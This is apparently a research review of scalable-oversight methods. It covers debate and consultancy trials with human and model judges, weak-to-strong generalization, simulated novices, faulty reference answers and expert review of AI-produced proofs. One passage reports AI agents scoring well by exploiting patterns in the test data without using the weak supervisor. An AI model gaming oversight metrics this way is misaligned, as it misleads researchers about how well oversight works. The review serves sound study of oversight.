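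The likely reason is that mainstream judges trusted the consultant too much. When it argued against their initially correct answers, mainstream judges kept those answers only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptics. When it correctly argued against a wrong answer, 77.5% of mainstream judges and 72.1% of skeptics ended up with the right one. The skeptics' caution therefore protected many right answers while preventing few corrections, though each of these figures comes from only 40 to 76 sessions.

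The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so the experiment compares beliefs more than skill. Debate's advantage over consultancy, which uses a single adviser, was larger for people with low initial confidence. Their final accuracy was 76.7% with debate and 56.4% with consultancy, compared with 70.7% and 63.4% for people with high initial confidence.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for their experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person judged one debate or took part in one consultancy, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters or the consultant.

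Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell slightly from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate result is encouraging, but it comes from only about 90 people, who happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. With so few people, the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. People who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than the others, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

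Confidence after the debate was more informative. When Carro and colleagues combined these results with those from people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of judgments were right. Among the 28% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. Developers could therefore use only the confident judgments, but they would have to discard most judgments, and a quarter of those they kept would still be wrong.

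The same experiments provide evidence on two questions in AISI's agenda. When several people's votes were combined, with more weight given to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

### Interactive oversight by non-expert users

Another approach is to ask people to make small decisions instead of judging answers they don't understand. Zhou and colleagues built a system that divides the plan for a website into a tree of such decisions. The user can choose between options, rank them, or reply that they don't know or don't care. After each set of questions, the system updates the remaining ones to fit the user's preferences. It then writes the requirements document. The document's score is the share of the intended requirements it satisfies.

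The paper's main result is that the score with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose 54%, from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554. But Google's coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, so the improvement over the best simple method was only about 19%. The table makes the same comparison for all three models.

| Model | No interaction | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
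| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The method gave the best overall score for each model, although the advantage was tiny for Claude. These results come from 37 websites and a simulated user. Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert to work on ten cases with GPT-5, and the documents improved as that person made more decisions. Because they hired only one person, they couldn't measure how the result depends on the user's skill.

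They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. Rewarding it only for getting fewer "don't care" replies from the simulated non-expert user raised its score from 0.527 to 0.536. When the reward also included grades that stood in for an expert's, the score reached 0.559.

The method relies on users knowing what they want, so it wouldn't help someone decide whether a proof is valid or a diagnosis is correct unless the system could break the question into parts the person already understood. Zhou and colleagues also warn that early misunderstandings can accumulate as the system builds on them. Irving and Askell had a similar worry about debate.

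### What is known about the threshold

None of these experiments shows debate helping skilled people and harming unskilled ones. Results from Rahman and colleagues and from Carro and colleagues suggest that less confident people gain at least as much as others, but confidence is only a rough guide to skill.

Experiments with AI judges suggest the judge's general ability may be the wrong thing to measure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models, in which a stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three pairs, but the judge's ability to solve the problems alone didn't predict which ones. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of its logic puzzles but benefited from debate, while a small Qwen model could solve 52% of its programming problems and didn't benefit.

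Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs and two kinds of task. It fits the human results, since people in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment tended to look for agreement with the model when they were supposed to check it.

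The number of rounds may matter too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used AI judges instead of human raters for training, weakened the judge and compared debates of different lengths. When the judge saw only an answer and a criticism of it, the critic easily swayed it. Letting the first debater reply helped the weak judge more than the standard one. Training with the weak judge and a reply reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply. This is evidence against a fixed skill threshold, and against the simple model in which longer debates make a weak judge worse.

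The hypothesis could still be right, because the human experiments haven't given debaters much chance to exploit weak judges. Irving and Askell were concerned with debaters who have learned which arguments win. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. prompted ordinary models to argue, without training them against the people who judged them. A fair test would train separate debaters against novices, people with some training, and experts, then compare each group of judges' accuracy with and without debate on the same questions.

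## Using weaker AI models in place of human novices

Training debaters against several groups of human judges would be very expensive. Even a simple trial with people can take weeks to set up, each question may take a participant tens of minutes, and researchers usually have to revise a protocol several times before it works. So they often use a weaker AI model as the judge instead. A trial with a model takes hours, and researchers can change one detail and run it again with a judge that doesn't remember the questions.

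*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, for example, compared ten setups, including debates and consultancies of different lengths, using six kinds of adviser and 100 questions. People would have needed about 1,000 hours to judge every combination at 11 minutes each, the average in Rahman and colleagues' trial. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

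A weaker model is a useful substitute for a novice only if it responds to a protocol roughly as a novice would. A model with the same accuracy as a novice may still have different knowledge and make different mistakes.

### Artificial sandwiching

In 2022, while setting up his own sandwiching experiments, Samuel Bowman proposed "artificial sandwiching", in which a deliberately weakened model takes the place of the non-expert. For example, a small model could judge a debate between larger ones about exam questions, or a model that can read only short passages could question one that can read a whole book. He saw this as a quick way to check ideas before trying them with people, but still gave priority to the human experiments.

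Bowman's main doubt was whether the two models would be misaligned in any interesting sense. If they differ only in ability, the weaker model should ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it. Debate avoids this problem because researchers can tell one debater to defend a wrong answer, but many other protocols have no built-in opponent.

One reader objected that the proposal leaves out the interesting part of sandwiching, which is communicating a goal to a more capable model. Someone who wants an AI to write an essay has to explain what kind of essay they want, even if the AI is the better writer. A debate about a multiple-choice question doesn't require this, because the goal is just to find the right answer. The reader suggested giving the small model a hidden goal and testing whether it could get the large model to pursue that goal.

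Zhou and colleagues later did something similar with a simulated user that had been told what a website should do. This partly answers the objection, but researchers have to write down a goal before they can give it to a model, while real people often work out what they want along the way.

Another reader proposed a chess experiment in which a weak program would learn from a strong one that sometimes suggested random moves, or moves chosen by a program trained to lose subtly. Researchers could then control exactly how unreliable the advice was. Bowman wasn't sure that learning from such a noisy signal was a problem specific to alignment, and he preferred text-based experiments because researchers could later adapt them for people.

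### Debate with model judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with model judges on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters and the consultant, and four models, all now long out of date, served as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one used images that everyone could see.

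The table compares debate with having the judge answer alone, without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was at a disadvantage only when the article was hidden. The two middle judges are therefore the best evidence about oversight without hidden sources, and they gained little or nothing from debate. Even when debate helped judges with a hidden article, letting them read the article helped more.

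Debate had an advantage over consultancy when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, where the consultant argued unopposed, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater opposed the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones.

Some of the results may depend on the judge being a model. Judges often favored an answer because of its position, and asking them to reason first made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models' training had prepared them to answer questions directly rather than to weigh debates. If so, debate could fail with a model judge for a reason that doesn't apply to people. They named the lack of human judges as a limitation.

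### Weak-to-strong generalization

A judge in a debate gets help from stronger models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when a weak supervisor gets no help and a strong model must learn from its flawed labels. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

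The large model might simply copy the small one's mistakes. But if it already has the relevant knowledge, the labels may only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured this with the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy after weak supervision − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy after correct supervision − weak supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the weak supervisors scored 79.2%, the strong models trained on their labels scored 82.5%, and the strong models trained on correct labels scored 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46.

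In Burns and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. It was usually about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of judgment that RLHF depends on. Rewarding the strong model for confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the two models differed most in size, but no method worked well on every task.

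Burns and colleagues name two important differences between this setup and people supervising a superhuman system. One is how easily the strong model can imitate its supervisor's errors. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The strong models in the experiment were much less likely to have learned to predict a smaller model's mistakes, and larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones. Further tests suggested that strong models learn better from flawed labels when the errors are hard to imitate. A common human misconception might be very easy to imitate, in which case these results are too optimistic.

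The other difference is that the strong models' training data already contained human answers to similar questions, so the weak labels may only have drawn out what the models had learned from those answers. Human writing wouldn't contain examples of a superhuman system's most advanced abilities, so those abilities might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise an image model whose earlier training used no labels. The supervised model still outperformed AlexNet.

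The weak supervisors had also trained on correct answers to the task, so their remaining errors were those that this training hadn't fixed. Most human novices in a sandwiching experiment have had no such training. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether the results look similar when third graders supervise the strongest models.

More recent work shows that a high PGR can be misleading. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only half a percentage point, which could have been noise.

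The agents also found ways to score well on other tasks without using the weak supervisor. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In programming, they grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. Neither trick would help people supervise a system whose answers they couldn't check.

### Whether a weak model errs as a novice does

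PGR and accuracy count errors without considering which questions they occur on. Goel and colleagues started from an existing measure, error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If the observed agreement is 91%, the error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

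One study found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, answering 51% correctly while the small Qwen model answered 41% correctly. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

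Using a weaker model in place of a human novice can make oversight look harder or easier than it is. A model judge may share a debater's blind spot and accept an error that a human novice would question. It may also know that a moving object doesn't need a constant push to keep moving, and so do well with a protocol that would fail with people who think it does.

The same uncertainty affects weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues found that strong models gained more when their errors differed from the supervisor's, partly because the supervisor knew some things that the strong model didn't. If a strong model's errors differ more from people's than from a weak model's, human supervision might work better than these experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues' concern about imitation suggests that it might work worse, and neither experiment shows which effect would be larger.

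Choosing a smaller model doesn't make its mistakes more like a human novice's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to wrong options with how often students chose them, and found moderate correlations. Small models made more mistakes than large ones, but the probabilities they gave to the wrong options matched the students' choices no better.

Researchers can instead tell a capable model to act like a novice, but this often fails. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected 71,789 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six. The pupils answered 69% correctly. Six models told to answer as typical fifth graders who might make mistakes scored between 96% and 98%. Newer and more capable versions were even less realistic. The spread of the pupils' scores looked more like random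 guessing than like any model's scores.

Balog and Bakken got closer by restricting what the model could use. To imitate a child's working memory, they had it extract a limited number of statements from the text and answer from those alone. This approach suits reading tests, where the answer is in the text. It would be harder to imitate a physics novice this way, because the researchers would also have to remove the model's knowledge of physics.

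*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" things. Models with only their initial training on text can reproduce many typical human errors, but usually make them less often than people do. The paper proposes having a second model estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and using that estimate to reject some answers.

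Even a simulated novice with a realistic score may reason unrealistically. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models continued students' hesitant, fragmentary reasoning with smooth and consistent explanations. Giving the models more context made this worse. The models also overestimated how often the students would succeed. A protocol meant to help confused people could look better than it is if the simulated judge is never confused.

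Adding random errors wouldn't be enough either. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should specify what a simulated learner knows, which methods it can use, and which misconceptions cause its errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing whether the simulated errors match those that students actually make and whether they are varied. A model that repeated a single common mistake would fail the test for variety.

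### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave their debates about unfamiliar technologies to both people and models. In one condition, the models answered normally. In another, the researchers told the models to hold a general belief about the topic, and half of these beliefs were true and half were false.

| Judge | Normal, before debate | Normal, after | Assigned belief, before debate | Assigned belief, after |
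|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

Without an assigned belief, these models already knew most of the answers, so they weren't novices and debate could add little. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate fails with judges who don't know the subject.

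With assigned beliefs, the models' overall accuracy started close to 50%, but they weren't like people who are unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time with a true belief and 13.1% with a false one. Debate moved these figures further apart, to 93.4% and 8.1%. Judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. When a judge stuck to a false belief, the researchers couldn't tell whether it found the arguments weak or was just following instructions.

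The choice of model would also have changed the conclusion. A researcher who tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned a protocol that seemed to help people, but would have kept it after testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs.

Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a group of people. Discussion barely changed the accuracy of human groups, but when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different simulated backgrounds, so either difference could explain the improvement.

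In Rahman and colleagues' experiments on COVID-19 claims, people and GPT-4o were about equally accurate after debate (70.1% and 69.8%), but they gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. Judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree 58% of the time, so the error consistency is only about 0.24. In consultancy, people and GPT-4o agreed 52.2% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than a coin flip. People also disagree with each other, so these figures would be easier to interpret alongside the agreement rate between two human judges.

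Giving GPT-4o the participants' demographic details and beliefs raised agreement to 64.7% in consultancy but did not raise it in debate. It also raised accuracy after debate to 77.3%, well above that of the people GPT-4o was meant to imitate. Accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's background, but the debaters that the human participants judged did not have this information. All the judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was 10 percentage points for people and 19 for a small Qwen model.

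A model can also agree with people about which arguments are better but apply different standards. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models' ratings of debate speeches agreed with people's ratings about as well as people agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores. If a model like this were the judge in an oversight experiment, it might rank answers much as people do but reject more of them.

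### Screening with models and confirming with people

It makes sense to use both models and people as judges. With models, researchers can test hundreds of variations and find practical problems, such as debaters who concede too early or a judge that favors whichever answer comes first. They can then test the few most promising protocols with people and use those results to estimate how much the protocols help.

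The main risk is that the screening removes protocols that would have worked. Using several judges of different abilities reduces this risk, since Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that a judge can be too weak to benefit or too strong to need help. Researchers should also try a few of the rejected protocols with people. Otherwise, they won't find out how often the models reject good ones.

Researchers need to know how much people differ from each other before they can decide how much to trust a model judge. Balog and Bakken split their real pupils into two groups and compared the distributions of their scores. On a measure where 0 means identical, the two groups differed by 0.006, while the simulated pupils differed from the real ones by 0.63 to 0.77. An oversight experiment could compare two groups of novices in the same way. A model would be a good substitute if it differed from one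 group about as little as the other group did.

A comparison between the model and human novices should cover more than overall accuracy. The model should do worse on the same questions as people, accept right answers and wrong answers at about the same rates, and change its answers in response to similar arguments. For screening protocols, it matters most that models and people rank them in the same order. Agreement on the order of two protocols is weak evidence, because a random ranking would match the human one half the time, compared with one time in 120 for five protocols.

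Researchers also need to check this on protocols and subjects that they didn't use to adjust the simulated novice. If they use a model to pick the best of several hundred protocols, they may pick one that exploits the model's peculiarities, much as the AI agents exploited patterns in the test data. They then need to test the chosen protocol with people, even if the model's results closely matched people's on the first few protocols.

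If a model agrees well with novices, that would justify using it only in place of novices. Experts fixate on familiar solutions and misjudge what others find difficult, so researchers would have to compare a model with experts before using it in place of experts.

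## Where reference answers come from when models outrun experts

Sandwiching works only if someone can tell when the model is wrong. In 2021 Cotra could assume such people existed, because a professional programmer or translator was plainly better than GPT-3. By late 2026 such people are hard to find in many subjects. In October, for example, OpenAI released 722 papers with new mathematical results. Its models had taken three hours per result on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Mathematicians usually need much longer than that to referee a paper.

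Researchers can use an older model, as some do with GPQA, but they would be studying mistakes that current models may no longer make. Otherwise they have to find tasks that people still do better than models, or get the reference answers from something other than an expert's judgment.

### Where people still lead

Visual perception is one of the weakest areas of current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, arranged in 136 groups of four closely related questions. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. Across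 18 models, about 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, usually by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting.

The best models did better on a single try than a typical rater. Individual raters, working without tools, answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four raters solved. The researchers didn't test whether people would be right 16 times in a row, so the results don't show that people are better than the models.

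Other tests of perception give mixed results. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 16% of 2,876 items in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting items. But in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than people on questions about relative position (94.2% against 87.2%) and whether objects were near each other (85.6% against 71.3%). The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

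Perception is also an awkward domain for sandwiching. Almost anyone who can see the picture can answer, so experimenters would have to create novices by hiding the picture or showing it only briefly. That would test the same kind of gap as the QuALITY stories.

Software offers a more useful lead. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change to it. In the harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. One common test is whether a model that fixes a bug also finds the same bug in similar code that the request didn't mention.

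Maintainers know what their project needs, and programmers who are new to it could serve as the less skilled evaluators. This would be a natural sandwiching experiment, but it would take a lot of expert time, since the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The changes they had originally accepted often needed more work before they could serve as reference solutions, and in 80% of tasks the reference solution differs from the original change. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the accepted version. The scores also don't show that a skilled programmer from outside the project would do better than the models.

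### What wrong reference answers do to a result

Suppose evaluators judge whether each answer is right or wrong, and a share e of the reference verdicts is wrong at random. An evaluator with a true accuracy of a gets credit for being right when the reference is right, and for being wrong when the reference is wrong too. The measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of reference answers are wrong (e = 10%), true accuracies of 95% and 80% appear as 86% and 74%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 12 because wrong references multiply every difference by 1 − 2e. Scores closer to 50% are also noisier, so an experiment would need about 2.4 times as many judgments to detect the smaller difference equally well.

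*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula, which comes from work on imperfect screening tests. Researchers who know e can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the measured accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2e. In the example, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives 95% again.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't identify which references are wrong, and this matters more as models improve. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 97% accuracy, and 5% of the reference answers are wrong. The researchers will count 7.7% of the model's answers as errors. Of these, 2.85 percentage points are real errors and 4.85 are correct answers marked wrong because the reference is wrong. About 63% of the "errors" that evaluators are supposed to catch would be correct answers.

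Experts' mistakes are also systematic, so evaluators may share them. A physicist writing an answer key might wrongly put 20 watts for the conveyor belt problem, and so might many of the evaluators. Suppose that 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions have wrong reference answers because of a false belief that experts and evaluators share. Without help, the evaluators get 70 of the other 90 questions right and all 10 with wrong reference answers wrong. Their true accuracy is 70%, but they score 80% because those 10 wrong answers match the key.

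Now suppose a debate helps them get 78 of the 90 and eight of the ten right. Their true accuracy rises to 86%, but their score is still 80%. The experiment would find no benefit from a protocol that had removed more than half of their errors. If the same number of reference answers had been wrong at random, the scores would have been about 66% without the debate and 79% with it, and the benefit would have been easy to see.

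### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in many subjects. It excludes exact-answer questions that a model got right. Reviewers didn't have to check an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

Discarding questions that models get right tends to raise the share with wrong reference answers, because a model that finds the true answer will disagree with a wrong reference answer, and the question will be kept. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so about a fifth of the final set is faulty. If models solve 95% of the sound questions, that share rises to about half. This filter therefore becomes a less reliable way to find hard questions as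 models improve.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading based on published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organizers put the rate at 18% in their own check.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions fixed ambiguous wording or a flawed explanation, so these figures don't mean that most answers were wrong. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty.

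The auditors, who work for the AI developer Alibaba, used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, and experts made the final decisions. This method is still least likely to find mistakes that models and experts share, and an evaluator may well share them too.

Agreement among ordinary people doesn't guarantee a sound question either. Kelly and colleagues kept only the question groups whose original question was solved by at least three of four raters. They then audited the 251 remaining groups and dropped 115 of them because of ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

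### Substitutes for an expert's judgment

Researchers can get reference answers in at least five other ways, each of which leaves something untested.

| Source | What it settles | What stays uncertain | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem is the one people meant | Judging whether a result matters |
| Strong game engine | Which move is better in most positions | Very close positions | Weighing conflicting goals |
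| Later outcome | What happened | Whether a forecast was sound or lucky | Judging advice that nobody followed |
| Planted error | The altered step is wrong | Whether the rest is right | Noticing errors nobody thought to plant |
| Expert panel with more time | What careful experts conclude | Whether they share a mistake | Judging work beyond the panel's understanding |

Chess engines are much stronger than any person, so an experiment like deception chess could use even grandmasters as evaluators. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, databases give the exact result of perfect play. In other positions, an engine's evaluation is an estimate, which a stronger engine may revise. Engines rate only the move, so an evaluator who picks the right move for a bad reason gets full credit.

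Later outcomes work well as reference answers for forecasts, and neither the model nor the experts can know them in advance. But a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. To be fairly sure that events an evaluator calls 60% likely happen 70% of the time, researchers need close to a hundred such events. And if a doctor rejects the treatment a model recommends, nobody learns how the patient would have done on it.

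Planted errors, as in *FindTheFlaws*, can also test whoever supplies the reference answers. In *VeRA* (2026), a judge sees five versions of an answer, two correct and three altered. On 50 competition mathematics problems that people had also judged, requiring four correct verdicts let one bad problem through and rejected three good ones, while requiring all five let no bad problems through but rejected 14 good ones. A strict standard can therefore discard many usable questions, possibly including the hardest ones, which the experiment most needs.

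Panels may be the only option for questions about interpretation or values. *HEART-Bench* (2026) contains questions about what a particular character would do. Three experts who couldn't see the answer key all chose the keyed answer on 157 of 176 questions. A fourth expert, who could see the key, upheld it on the other 19. The first result is better evidence that the key is correct, because seeing the key can cause confirmation bias.

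Adding AI models to a panel saves less effort than it seems to. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three models to find what is wrong with a mathematical argument, and warns that their errors aren't independent. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to measure and correct a model judge's error rates with the number needed to check a random sample of answers directly. Correcting the judge took fewer labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images.

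### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof is one that a computer can check step by step against basic rules of logic. Writing one for a difficult theorem used to take mathematicians years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and is written in Lean, the most popular language for formal proofs.

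Even a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove might go unnoticed. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. In some fields, a person has to read thousands of lines of definitions to find out what a theorem states.

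The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. It says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. These zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, but the statement of the hypothesis fits on one line of Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

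A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. One of them took 3 minutes and 15 seconds (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

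The release also proves a similar result for a larger family of functions. Those statements were Alpöge's own, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out, so people had to check their meaning after the proof appeared.

The mathematicians who certified the proof were the less skilled evaluators, and they reached a reliable verdict without following the argument. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported on November 22 that nobody had understood the proof yet. A week earlier, Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts article, had said that believing a Lean-checked result is "basically an appeal to authority". That seems too strong, since anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the proof. But Friedman is right that the check doesn't give people the understanding they'd need to judge a similar argument without Lean.

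### The review of Anthropic's lattice results

Cryptographers faced a question they couldn't settle with Lean. On November 16, Anthropic shared results on lattice cryptography with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Lattice cryptography is meant to withstand quantum computers, and the main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, the kind that US standards use. These results are unrelated to the weaknesses in older cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported to the US government.

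Lean had checked the proofs, but that didn't settle whether the standards were still safe. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack currently needs vastly more computation against them than older attacks do. With the new attack, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack is significant because the computation it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected when the lattices grow in a certain way. The reviewers expected it to improve soon, but left open whether improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. They recommended continuing the move to the new standards and using the highest security level each application can support.

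The reviewers relied on AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost. An estimate that was much too high would have made the standards look safer than they are. The margin here is large enough that a moderate error wouldn't matter, but in a closer case it could.

They also counted Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the model searched, which no proof checker can establish. The group therefore asked AI labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

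### What researchers could record from such cases

Reviews like these could provide data on experts overseeing a system that knows more than they do. Before talking to each other or consulting a model, each reviewer could write down how likely the result is to be correct and how much computation an attack would take. They could then record how long they worked and which claims they checked themselves, took from a model or accepted from the developer. A Lean check or a later attack would eventually show whether some of their estimates were right. Researchers could also ask graduate students and cryptographers from other specialties to do the same, to compare evaluators at several levels of skill.

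The two cases are seriously limited as data because the proofs were correct, so a reviewer who accepted every theorem would have had a perfect record. Researchers also need wrong results, and OpenAI's 722 papers may include some. About 55% came without Lean code, and three of these have already been retracted because of a sign error. Specialists could judge a sample of the others before anyone formalizes them. Researchers could add papers with planted errors so that the sample contains enough wrong ones.

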